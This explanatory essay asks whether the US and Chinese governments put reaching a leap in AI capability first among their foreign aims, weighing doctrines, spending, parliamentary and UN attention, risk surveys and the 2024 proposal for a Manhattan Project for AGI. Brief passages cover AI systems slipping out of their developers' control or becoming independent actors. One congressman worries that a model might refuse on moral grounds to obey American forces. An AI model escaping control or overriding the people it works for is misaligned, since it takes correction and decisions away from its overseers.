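# Is being first to a leap in AI capability the main geopolitical priority of governments?

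## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

Governments compete over artificial intelligence (AI) in many ways, including funding research, courting investors, buying AI systems for their armed forces and banning the sale of advanced chips to countries they distrust. Many people who write about AI believe that, at least in the United States and China, all this activity has one aim, which is to reach a sudden leap in AI capability before any rival does. They also believe this aim now comes before everything else those governments want abroad. This claim is about what governments want, so its truth doesn't depend on whether or when such a leap happens.

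The answer depends heavily on what counts as a leap. A capability discontinuity is a jump in what AI systems can do that is much larger and faster than the earlier trend would predict, so fast but steady progress does not count. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Either could arrive by a jump or by small steps. Transformative AI is a looser term, defined by its effects, for AI that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Usage of these terms varies. RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).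 The editors let each contributor define "AGI" and "race", and pointed readers to an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China.

A frontier race is competition between states to be first to a sudden leap in AI capability. Competition over AI in general is much wider and covers market share, technical standards, engineers and the supply of compute. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that firms use to train and run AI. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods or services to named countries, are part of this wider competition, and here they apply mainly to advanced AI chips. Diffusion, the spread of existing AI through firms, public services and armed forces, is also part of it. A country can do well at diffusion without ever building a frontier model, which is one of the most capable AI systems at a given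 time.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that the first to make a leap in AI capability could take everything is best known from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote that definition and treat such an advantage as what would make a race worthwhile. The holder of this advantage, which could be a company rather than a state, would be able to impose its will on all rivals.

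Vladimir Putin made a political version of this claim in 2017, when he said that whoever became the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world. The blog essay *From Technical Goal to Geopolitical Weapon* repeats the remark and dates the official start of the race to it. One remark is weak support for that date. Putin was talking about leadership in the whole field and didn't mention a threshold or a sudden leap, and his remark didn't commit any Russian government money.

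In "Situational Awareness", a series of essays from 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described a race to superintelligence with China as the opponent, and thought AGI by 2027 quite plausible. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he argued that superintelligence would bring a century of military progress in less than ten years. He also argued that automated labour could push economic growth to tens of per cent a year, so that the leading countries' economies would be far ahead of the others within a decade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that people in American policy circles reportedly read the essays.

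Many authors have since come to take the race as given. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2025), an American think tank, states in a memo on AGI that the world's two largest economies openly compete for leadership in it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the geopolitics of AI the "primary battleground" between the United States and China, and its author regrets that winner-takes-all thinking has taken hold in Washington. Other specialists, in a panel discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race to AGI, because they saw the two countries on different paths.

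### Four parts, and three weaker claims

To test the claim one has to take it apart. For any given government it comes to this:

1. The government expects a capability discontinuity.
2. It believes that whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage.
3. It organises its money, laboratories and laws so as to be first.
4. It ranks being first above every other external aim, including territory, trade, alliances and peace with the rival.

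Some of these can be true of a government without the others. A government might expect a leap but fear it, and so try to stop anyone, itself included, from making it. It might believe that a leap is coming and that being first would bring an advantage, but still leave the work to private firms. It might spend heavily on the effort but abandon it as soon as it threatened a trade agreement or raised the risk of war.

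The definition of racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper fits the organising part well. An actor races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI development come mainly from the goal of getting AGI sooner than others. Such an actor prioritises avoiding anything that might slow its own development, including safety rules, and slowing its competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in a footnote that a race needs a clearly defined goal state. Competition over GDP is not a race, because there is no level of output at which it ends and the countries behind have lost. A decisive strategic advantage would be such a goal state, and they cannot see what else could be. On this view, a government that wants the largest AI industry, or the best model in any given year, is competing but not racing.

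Their definition, however, does not rank AI against a state's other priorities. It covers only what a state does about AI, so a state could meet it in full while putting AI second whenever AI conflicted with defending its borders. The claim is remarkable because it ranks AI first, and speeches cannot establish that ranking. Establishing it requires evidence of revealed priority, which is what a government shows it values most by giving up other things for it.

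Much of the evidence people offer for the claim supports one of three weaker claims. The first, that AI matters to states, is beyond dispute. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, writes in *Sharper* (2026) that AI has become "a strategic priority" for Beijing and Washington, which allows for several others. The second is that states want to lead in AI, as they want to lead in aircraft or medicines. CNAS (2025) called the Sino-American contest over AI the defining technological rivalry of a generation, which ranks it first among technologies but does not compare it with Taiwan or tariffs. The third is that some officials want to win a frontier race. In 2024 an advisory commission of the US Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, but a government can decline to do what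 a commission recommends. If the strong claim is true, all three weaker ones are true as well, so evidence for them is easily mistaken for evidence of the strong claim, even though they do not imply it.

### Whether being first confers a lasting advantage

Whether the claim is true depends on what governments believe about the advantage of being first, even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A state could pursue an advantage that does not exist. If the case for a lasting advantage were overwhelming, one could presume that any well-informed government accepted it. But experts dispute it, so one has to find out what each government thinks.

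*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the case for the advantage of being first the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, once AI systems do most AI research, the supply of human experts no longer limits progress. Each generation of systems builds the next one faster, so a small lead grows until no rival can catch up. The leader then uses the same systems to build military power through cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences, drone swarms and factories that build more factories. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, shut down their AI programmes and stop them from rebuilding.

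The argument holds only if the leader stays in control of its own systems. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine think it would not, and that it would then lose along with everyone else. People who hold what they call the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing order between states. A government that believed either doctrine would have little reason to race.

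The claim also has an economic version that doesn't depend on a breakthrough weapon. RAND researchers have proposed the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that turns into lasting dominance because capabilities, real-world deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another. A country with the best laboratory but an economy slow to adopt AI would not start that cycle, so even on this argument being first is only part of what matters.

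The main reply is that a lead may be too small to bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare AI capability to a ladder. Believers in the race seem to imagine a particular rung from which the leader dominates everyone on the rung below. But dominance may require being on rung 30 when the rival is on rung 15, in which case reaching any single rung first would not be decisive. Several things keep gaps small. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns at the frontier. Followers can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). States can also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a consensus that AI companies are at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five withstands the best-resourced state attackers. Finally, a rival that feared subjugation could sabotage or bomb a data centre.

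They do not think this settles the question, because better algorithms might let each system find still better ones, fast enough for a large gap to open before anyone could react. But such rapid progress would also make it harder for any government to control the result.

James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a country leading in AI could not dominate another nuclear power by force unless it removed that power's ability to destroy cities in reply. An enormous number of things would have to go right in a single disarming strike, and nobody can rehearse one under real conditions. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because the other side could smuggle warheads in, as traffickers do with drugs. A state with swarms of AI-guided drones would therefore still find it too dangerous to invade a nuclear-armed state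 that lacked AGI. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first implies no sudden leap in classical military advantage. Military AGI may also have weaknesses of its own. Because current AI combines impressive results with odd, basic failures, Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a military AGI would have blind spots that determined enemies could find, especially when it was new.

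These objections do not refute the claim. Fearon's argument applies only to the conquest of nuclear powers. Rivals could still outgrow them, and countries without nuclear weapons get little comfort from the argument. The argument from catching up is strong if progress stays gradual and much weaker if there is a real discontinuity. An opinion piece of April 2026, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, takes the gradual view. It argues that AI has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, and that the American lead over China in frontier models had shrunk to two or three months. But the size of that lead describes the recent past, and someone who expects a leap would answer that a few months might be enough once it began. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* makes the more modest point that the two countries ahead in frontier models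 will not necessarily gain the most economically from AI.

The most useful tool for checking whether a government holds the belief is the framework in Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026). Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. He names five mechanisms through which a superpower could gain or lose from it: growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the systems, and wider political consequences. Loss of control is clearly a way to lose, while the political consequences could help or hurt. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) also reports the five mechanisms.

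An official who believes in a lasting advantage should be able to explain how being first would produce it and why a rival arriving a year later could not do the same. If the official can point only to growth from the wide use of AI, that is a reason for spreading the technology rather than for racing to be first. The official would also worry about theft, since a lead does not last if a rival can copy it.

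### When a state would start to sprint

A government might hold all these beliefs and still do nothing dramatic because it thought the moment had not come. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) places that moment on a "runway" toward AGI, the stage at which the main theoretical breakthroughs have been made and the rest is engineering that money can speed up. Before that stage, extra money achieves little. Had Washington put 40% of GDP into military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no working bomb by 1935, since nobody yet knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had split the problem into pieces such as enrichment and metallurgy, and thousands of people could work on them at once. Levin and Maas call the extent to which a problem can be worked on in parallel its "surface area", and they expect a state to sprint toward AGI when that area has grown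 large enough.

They also estimate how big a sprint would be. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. Ordinary big science costs far less. The Human Genome Project cost the equivalent of $400 million a year, the Large Hadron Collider about $475 million a year to build, and the ITER fusion reactor just under $2 billion a year. The United States pays around $16 billion a year for the F-35 fighter programme, which offers a much more ordinary military advantage.

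The change would be sudden. Levin and Maas imagine each government repeatedly asking itself whether any amount of money would let it sprint to AGI. As long as the answer is no, it gives up little by cooperating. Once the answer is yes, it has to assume that its rival has reached the same answer, and it may start sprinting at once to be safe, even if it is unsure that the science is ready. The lack of a sprint today is therefore weak evidence that there won't be one next year. A sprint also wouldn't prove that a leap was near, because governments sometimes misjudge. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what Levin and Maas regard as a premature attempt at AGI.

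A state that was waiting for a clear path to the leap before spending heavily would still act. It would want to know when that path appeared, limit its rival's access to the inputs for AI, and protect its best laboratories from spies. These measures cost far less than 0.4% of GDP, and most of them leave evidence.

### Six signs

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether a government has the priority.

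| Sign | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in strategy documents | The main security strategy puts reaching a leap in AI first above other external aims, and names aims that must yield to it | AI appears beside other technologies, as a means to growth or military strength |
| Leaders' time | The head of government runs the effort in person and stays with it through crises | Speeches and ceremonies, while wars, trade and elections fill the calendar |
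| Public money | Spending climbs within a few years toward the scale of Apollo | Research budgets of ordinary size, many of them for applications |
| Other aims sacrificed | When the AI lead collides with trade, alliances or votes at home, the lead wins | The lead gives way about as often as other aims do |
| State control and security of laboratories | The state directs the leading laboratories, vets their staff and guards their models like weapon designs | Firms choose their own research, hire abroad and publish their models |
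| Diplomacy | The government refuses limits on itself unless it can verify the rival's, and spends goodwill on slowing the rival | AI is one item on a long agenda, open to exchange for others |

Strategy documents are the easiest of these to check and among the easiest to misread. A ministry can call AI vital without committing to anything, and may do so to please voters, investors or the finance ministry. Drafting takes months or years, so a document can describe the priorities of officials who have since left or changed their minds. The terms are also ambiguous, since "leadership", "dominance" and "winning the race" can refer to a leap in capability, to chip exports or to the number of hospitals that use AI. The American executive branch added to the ambiguity on 29 September 2026, when it adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official name for all artificial intelligence. A document is more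 useful as evidence if it ranks aims explicitly or defines what would count as winning.

A leader's attention is better evidence of priorities than official documents are, because it is scarcer. But it also depends on events. A president who spends a month on a war has not shown that the war matters more to him than AI, because the war could not wait. A meeting with the heads of AI companies may be about a leap in capability, or about factories in a closely contested constituency. The best evidence comes from quiet weeks, and from what a leader raises with a rival when nothing has forced the subject.

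Spending may be the most misleading evidence of a government's priorities in AI, because private money stands in for public money. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, and private US investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. Levin and Maas used Apollo to estimate the cost of a sprint at $80 billion. The federal figure is about one twenty-fourth of that, while the private figure exceeds it. In 2020 they thought the private sector couldn't afford an effort of this size. They also took the lack of even multibillion-dollar annual funding for AI laboratories as a sign that the runway was still some way off, and by their own test that sign has since changed.

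The small public budget can therefore be read in two ways. The government may not care very much about being first, or it may care a great deal and see no reason to pay for what investors already finance. Its treatment of the firms can help show which reading is right, in particular whether it gives something up to help them get land, power and chips, and whether it cares which of them is ahead. However, much private money goes into serving customers with existing models, and the $3.3 billion leaves out defence.

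The most direct evidence that a government puts AI first would be what it sacrifices to stay ahead. Accepting a worse trade deal, an angry ally or a lost election for that purpose would reveal its priorities in a way that no speech could. But it is hard to tell what a government gave up, and for what. If staying ahead in AI has not yet conflicted with its other aims, it has not had to choose between them. A ban on selling chips might protect a lead in AI, punish a rival for something else, or please a domestic lobby. And a government that seems to give up its lead by selling chips to a rival may be hoping to keep that lead by making the rival dependent on its chips.

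Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that the evidence from AI laboratories pointed away from a race. Governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between leading laboratories and between countries, and developers of many frontier models released the weights, the numerical settings that let anyone run a copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect none of this in a real race. Their reasoning is sound, but a government might leave its firms alone because it believes they will progress faster that way. A state that vets staff and restricts access to models may also be guarding against criminals with powerful hacking tools, which it would do even if it had no wish to be first. Levin and Maas suggest watching in particular for abrupt changes, such as research policy that suddenly turns nationalist or opaque public funding for new partnerships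 with companies.

What governments believe about the advantage of being first affects their diplomacy, as a small game from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum shows. A state gets 4 points if it races while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the rival races. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the rival does, with 4 points against 3 if the rival holds back and 2 against 0 if the rival races. A government that saw its situation this way would break any agreement it could break unnoticed, and would expect its rival to do the same.

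Now suppose a government doubts that the winner gains a lasting advantage, so it values racing alone at only 3, and fears the accidents of a hurried contest, so it values a race between both sides at only 1. Racing then gains it nothing if the rival holds back (3 either way) and helps only if the rival races (1 rather than 0), so talks that might reassure both sides are worth having. According to the paper, only the order of these numbers is meaningful. A government's willingness to accept real limits is therefore some evidence that being first is not its main priority. Willingness to talk is much weaker evidence, since a state can use talks to slow its rival down. A summit statement that leaves AI out may only mean that the two sides could not agree on the wording.

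### What a secret programme could and could not hide

Secrecy is a partly fair reply to any argument from missing evidence about the programme. Levin and Maas noted in 2020 that a sprint need not gather its scientists at one isolated site. A state could covertly support private firms and spread the work over many sites, since computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than physics experiments. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's account of his study, Stokes thinks AI is in many respects harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres, electricity and skilled staff all have civilian uses and finding them does not show whether a hidden project exists. Miles Brundage, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that outside observers could tell from visible signals alone whether computing power serves civilian or military ends.

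Such a programme can hide its purpose more easily than its scale. Levin and Maas thought that a secret American or Chinese sprint would at least have produced persistent rumours, given how openly AI researchers worked, and they found no credible ones. That reasoning is weaker now to the extent that laboratories share less. Sacrifices in foreign policy are even harder to hide because they involve other governments. No state can secretly put up with a tariff or offend an ally. Secrecy therefore weakens the evidence from budgets and laboratories a good deal, the evidence from diplomacy somewhat, and the evidence from open sacrifices hardly at all. The claim cannot be tested if a visible programme counts as proof of the priority and the absence of one counts as proof of concealment.

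### How far one sign should move an opinion

To illustrate how to weigh a sign, suppose a reader thinks it 30% likely that a certain government puts being first to a leap in AI above all its other external aims. The number is invented. This estimate is more generous than it looks, because the claim has four parts that must all hold. It is equivalent to giving each part a probability of about 74%, assuming the parts before it are true (0.74⁴ ≈ 0.30).

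The government now lets its rival buy a scarce input that the rival needs for its own frontier models. The reader judges that a government with the priority would do this with probability 0.1, and a government without it with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares the two ways in which the sale could have come about:

- The claim is true and the sale happens: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.
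- The claim is false and the sale happens: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

The new probability is 0.03 divided by 0.38, or about 8%, so one decision has changed the claim from a serious possibility to an unlikely one.

But the sale might itself be a way of winning, because it could keep the rival from building its own industry or pay for the seller's next generation of chips. Suppose the reader finds this credible enough to raise the probability that a government with this priority would sell from 0.1 to 0.3. The first product becomes 0.09, and the new probability is 0.09 divided by 0.44, or about 20%. The sale still counts against the claim, but far less. Only the estimate of how likely such a government would be to sell has changed, so an argument about a real sale has to be mostly about the seller's reasons.

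The same arithmetic shows why statements that are easy to make are weak evidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a government with this priority would announce that it must win the AI race, and an 80% chance that a government without it would, because nearly all governments make such announcements. Hearing the announcement would then raise a reader's estimate that the government has the priority from 30% to about 33%.

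It also matters not to count the same evidence twice. If a second sale to the same rival counted as much as the first, the reader who had reached 8% would drop below 2%. But when both sales follow from a single decision to permit them, the second adds almost nothing. A reader who treated ten export licences as ten independent pieces of evidence would become almost certain that the claim is false after a single change in policy.

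## How much official attention AI gets, counted across countries

Parliaments publish transcripts of what their members say, so researchers can search for mentions of AI across dozens of countries at once instead of reading strategy documents one at a time. But the number of sessions that mention AI can't show that AI comes first unless it is compared with the total number of sessions, or at least with the number that mention war, trade or migration. Most published counts include neither comparison.

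### Parliaments

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), part of a yearly series from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has the widest count. It searched parliamentary records in 75 countries and territories for "artificial intelligence" in the local languages. It found 1,889 mentions in 2024, up 21.3% from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the 2016 total. The report counts each legislative session in which the term came up as one mention, whether AI was debated all day or only referred to in passing.

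Spain had the most mentions of AI in 2024, with 314, a sixth of the world total, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. None of the three is a serious contender in a frontier AI race. China, one of the two countries the claim is mainly about, is almost absent from the data because it can have at most one mention a year. Its National People's Congress meets annually and does not publish full proceedings, so the researchers could search only the premier's report on the work of the government.

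Stanford HAI also did not give the total number of sessions, so nobody can work out AI's share. To use invented totals, if the 75 legislatures held 10,000 sessions in 2024, AI came up in 19% of them, and if they held 30,000, it came up in 6%. Members also talked about many other things in those sessions. Growth doesn't show AI's share either, because a subject can grow ninefold from a small base and still get far less attention than health or defence.

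Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has no new count of mentions, but it does count AI laws in the G20. Between 2016 and 2025, the United States passed 25, South Korea 17, Italy nine and China one. The count is a poor measure of eagerness to win a race, since it would place China far behind Italy, and Stanford HAI warns that a single major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy*, a register updated monthly, lists inquiries, resolutions and working groups as well as laws, and has entries for 68 countries. It shows how widely the subject has spread, but not how much time any parliament gives it.

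Stanford HAI found that US House and Senate committee reports mentioned AI 136 times in 2023–24, 83.8% more than in the previous two years. The number of witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, then to 131 in 2023, after generative AI tools had reached the general public. In 2025 it was 102, so on this measure Congress paid less attention to AI than in 2023, although the models had improved a great deal.

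### What a mention of AI is usually about

The witness data are more useful than the other counts because Stanford HAI also sorted the witnesses by subject. Its figures for the House of Representatives, the more active chamber on most subjects, add up to 283 witnesses from 2017 to 2025.

| Subject of the hearing | House witnesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General AI governance | 60 | 21% |
| National security and defence | 49 | 17% |
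| Finance and economic policy | 36 | 13% |
| Research and innovation | 30 | 11% |
| Modernising government | 29 | 10% |
| Risks and protections for users | 20 | 7% |
| Privacy and legal questions | 18 | 6% |
| Education and workforce | 15 | 5% |
| Health, industry, transport and energy | 26 | 9% |

A frontier race would come up mainly in hearings on national security, and perhaps in those on general governance. If every witness in both groups had spoken only about the race, they would make up 109 of the 283 witnesses, or 39%. The true figure must be far lower, because national security hearings also cover drones, procurement and cyber defence, and governance hearings cover liability and labelling. If, as a guess, one in five of the security witnesses and one in ten of the governance witnesses spoke about reaching a leap before China, that would be about 16 witnesses, or 6% of the total. Counting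 all 283 as evidence of concern about the race would then overstate that concern about eighteenfold.

The same gap makes trends misleading. If a parliament hears 100 witnesses on AI one year, 6 of them on the race, and 130 the next year, 4 of them on the race, the count of AI witnesses rises by 30% while attention to the race falls by a third. A flat total could just as easily hide a sharp rise in talk about the race.

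The subjects that members of Congress raise when they are free to choose fit this picture. In spring 2026 a group of them met privately to talk about AI, according to a news story that the Office of Rep. Min reposted under the title *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether using someone's likeness in AI-made pornography should be illegal. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, objected to AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran. A keyword search would count all four concerns as attention to AI, but none was about being first to a leap in capability. The group also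 discussed fears of destruction, which is closer to the subject, though a legislator who fears a leap may want to prevent it. Elsewhere in Congress, members were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and money for the Department of Homeland Security.

Regulations show a similar spread. Stanford HAI counted 59 AI-related federal regulations in the United States in 2024. The Department of Health and Human Services issued 14 of them, more than any other agency. The Commerce Department, which runs export controls, issued 7, as many as the agency that administers public health insurance. By 2025 the Executive Office of the President had issued the most, with 28, but its orders covered school lessons in AI as well as exports and data centres.

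Keyword counts also miss talk that uses other words. A speech about chip exports or data-centre power may be about the race without containing the term "artificial intelligence". The American executive branch has also switched to the term "Super Intelligence", so counts of either term in its documents can't be compared with those from earlier years. A proper measurement would need people to read a random sample of passages on foreign policy, mark those in which the speaker expects a leap and wants to be first, and calculate their share of the sample. This would be slow, and it still would not show what the speaker would give up to be first.

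### Legislators who talk about AGI

Searching for "AGI" or "superintelligence" removes most of the noise. The LessWrong post *What Washington says about AGI* covered all of Congress in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI, and GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, their concern about existential risk and their focus on competition with China. Few members had said anything in public that took AGI seriously, and those who had came from both sides of politics. The author calls such summaries subjective and noisy and says AI wrote much of the code. If the search misses a local radio interview, the member's score will also be too low. These errors matter more for individual scores than for the general finding that few members take AGI seriously in public.

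The news site NOTUS compiled its own record of every member's views on AI in general, in *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, and found the results "strikingly partisan". If the parties divide over AI but not over AGI, a member's interest in one is a poor guide to their interest in the other.

Even an explicit mention of AGI may not express a wish to be first. At a House hearing on 25 June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI" (US Congress, 2025), which comes very close to a belief in a race. At the same hearing, Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. She asked whether a loss of control by any state, including the United States, could create an independent AI actor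 that everyone would have to face. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had frightened many of the committee's members. A count of members who mention AGI would include both Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda, although her worry is a reason for both sides to slow down.

Bernie Sanders went further on 3 September 2026, when he announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his call for a pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He would rank near the top of any count of legislators' attention to superintelligence, even though he wants to stop anyone from building it.

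### Speeches at the United Nations

Unlike legislators, who speak for themselves, speakers in the UN General Assembly's annual General Debate speak for their governments. They have only a few minutes to cover everything their government wants the world to hear, so their omissions are informative. Global Issues' *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023) reported that the UN's communications department had used AI to analyse the speeches of all 178 leaders and ministers who took part in 2023, and that climate, development and peace came out as the universal concerns. This count can rank subjects because it covered whole speeches and looked for all themes at once. But it is three years old, and governments talk about AI more now.

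The evidence for 2025 is descriptive. Before the UN General Assembly debate, Surasky (2025) expected three AI themes: models of governance, the environmental footprint, and the widening gap between digitally central and peripheral countries. Digital Watch, an observatory of digital policy, then collected what speakers said about technology. Its report on the fourth day, *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, includes warnings about children's mental health and disinformation, and a call from Malta for the UN to take up digital diplomacy. Digital Watch said governance and child safety stood out that day. It also noted that Türkiye was among the countries that wanted all states to be able to design and develop AI, that Mozambique asked for an active African role in setting standards, and that France warned of new risks from AI, cyber, space and quantum technologies. The fears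 these governments describe are of being left out or harmed, rather than of coming second to a rival superpower.

Digital Watch picked out only the digital passages, so readers can't tell from its reports how long the same speakers spent on Gaza, Ukraine or debt. The General Debate is also a poor place to look for evidence of an AI race, because a government that meant to be first would have little reason to tell the whole UN. Nearly every government would probably stay silent about a race there, whether or not it wanted to be first.

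The Security Council has less time to spare, but it held an open debate on AI and international peace and security in September 2025, its 10,005th meeting, and had to resume it twice. The second resumption, on 26 September, lasted just under 50 minutes, according to the record, *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (United Nations, 2025). In September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported that month.

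That briefing is only one example of how the Council spent its time. By long practice, the Council discusses the Palestinian question every month, and it also meets at short notice about other wars. A themed meeting is easier to arrange and commits nobody to anything, and the member holding the monthly presidency has a large say in whether it takes place. The briefing shows that AI had become important enough for the Council to hear from company heads in person, but not that AI ranked above the wars on its agenda. Its subject was a danger common to all states, which is as much a reason not to race as a sign that states are racing.

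### Surveys that rank threats

Surveys can make respondents judge AI against other subjects, a comparison that most counts lack. The best-known survey of this kind is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published on 14 January 2026. It asked over 1,300 experts from around the world, including some in government, to pick the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". Geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and supply chains as weapons) came first with 18%, and war between states came second with 14%. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came eighth with 4%, or roughly 50 people.

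A question that allows only one answer understates concern about a risk that many people would place second or third. For longer periods, the World Economic Forum ranked risks by how severe respondents expected them to be. AI came 30th for the period to 2028 and fifth for the period to 2036, while geoeconomic confrontation fell from first to 19th. The Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as still fairly distant, or as part of other risks such as war and disinformation. Most of these experts answered for themselves and not for any government.

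These ranks are less clear evidence about a frontier race than they seem. "Adverse outcomes" covers harm from anyone's AI, and an official who badly wanted his country to be first might rate it low because he expected its own systems to do good. The item on the Forum's list closest to fear of a rival's lead is "concentration of strategic resources and technologies", which ranks 11th over ten years among all respondents and 10th among those in government. Someone who sees AI mainly as a contest between the United States and China could also reasonably have chosen geoeconomic confrontation. Respondents may therefore have the race in mind, but the survey gives no support to the idea that officials rank it above everything else.

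The Munich Security Index is a survey of public opinion on risks, run jointly by the Munich Security Conference and the consultancy Kekst CNC, which published *Munich Security Index 2026* (Kekst CNC, 2026) on 10 February. It covers representative samples of around 1,000 people in each G7 country and in Brazil, India, China and South Africa. Respondents answered five questions about each risk, and the answers were weighted equally, so a risk can rank high without being anyone's greatest fear. In the G7, cyberattacks ranked first, economic or financial crisis second and disinformation campaigns by enemies third. In Germany 75% of respondents called cyberattacks one of their country's most serious risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference*, and 74% did so in Britain. In the other four countries climate change was the main worry, and cyberattacks had dropped from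 fourth place to eighth.

AI is not among the top three perceived risks in the G7, although it may add to people's fear of cyberattacks and disinformation. Democratic governments have some reason to attend to voters' fears, but a voter worried about hackers wants protection and has expressed no view on who should build the most capable model. Public rankings also change quickly, and AI could rise fast after one bad incident. Russia fell from second to eighth place between 2024 and 2025 while its war in Ukraine continued (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russia drops from 2nd to 8th among top perceived threats in G7*, 2026).

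## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in the commission's annual report, the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the USCC in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security, and the commission can only advise.

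All 12 commissioners voted for the report, and they picked the AGI programme as one of the ten most important of their 32 recommendations. They voted on the report as a whole, so the unanimous vote doesn't show how much each of them cared about AGI. If Congress had agreed, the United States would have been organising its money and laboratories to be first, which is the third of the four parts of the claim. That alone would not have shown what else Washington would give up for the programme.

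### What the two instruments do

The commission named two ways to carry out its plan. One was multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally votes money a year at a time, so a firm that builds a data centre for the government risks losing its customer before the building is finished. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit for several years at once, usually with compensation for the firm if the government cancels. The firm can then borrow against the contract and order chips and power equipment well in advance. The commission asked for funding to go with this authority but did not specify an amount.

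The other was a "DX" rating under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the US government move its orders ahead of private ones. The system has two ratings, DO and DX. A supplier must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before both. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Suppose a chipmaker can deliver 100,000 AI chips this quarter and has promised them all to cloud companies. If a DX order for 30,000 arrives, the cloud companies have to share the other 70,000. A drone manufacturer with a DO order would also have to wait behind the DX order.

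Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who worked in the White House in 2025, stressed in *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* (2024) that a DX rating does not allow the government to seize private property. The government would pay for what it took, but it would be first in line for every Nvidia chip, for capacity in existing data centres and for electrical transformers. Ball thought this came close to giving the government command-and-control powers over anything the programme needed, with an open-ended commitment to spend conceivably hundreds of billions of dollars.

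Few programmes hold a DX rating, but they include nuclear missiles and the submarines that carry them. Giving AGI the same rating would give it equal priority with the nuclear deterrent for scarce parts, and higher priority than most other weapons. This would show how the government ranks AGI against its other aims, at least within defence procurement. But a rating has no effect until an agency places an order, so this measure also depends on money.

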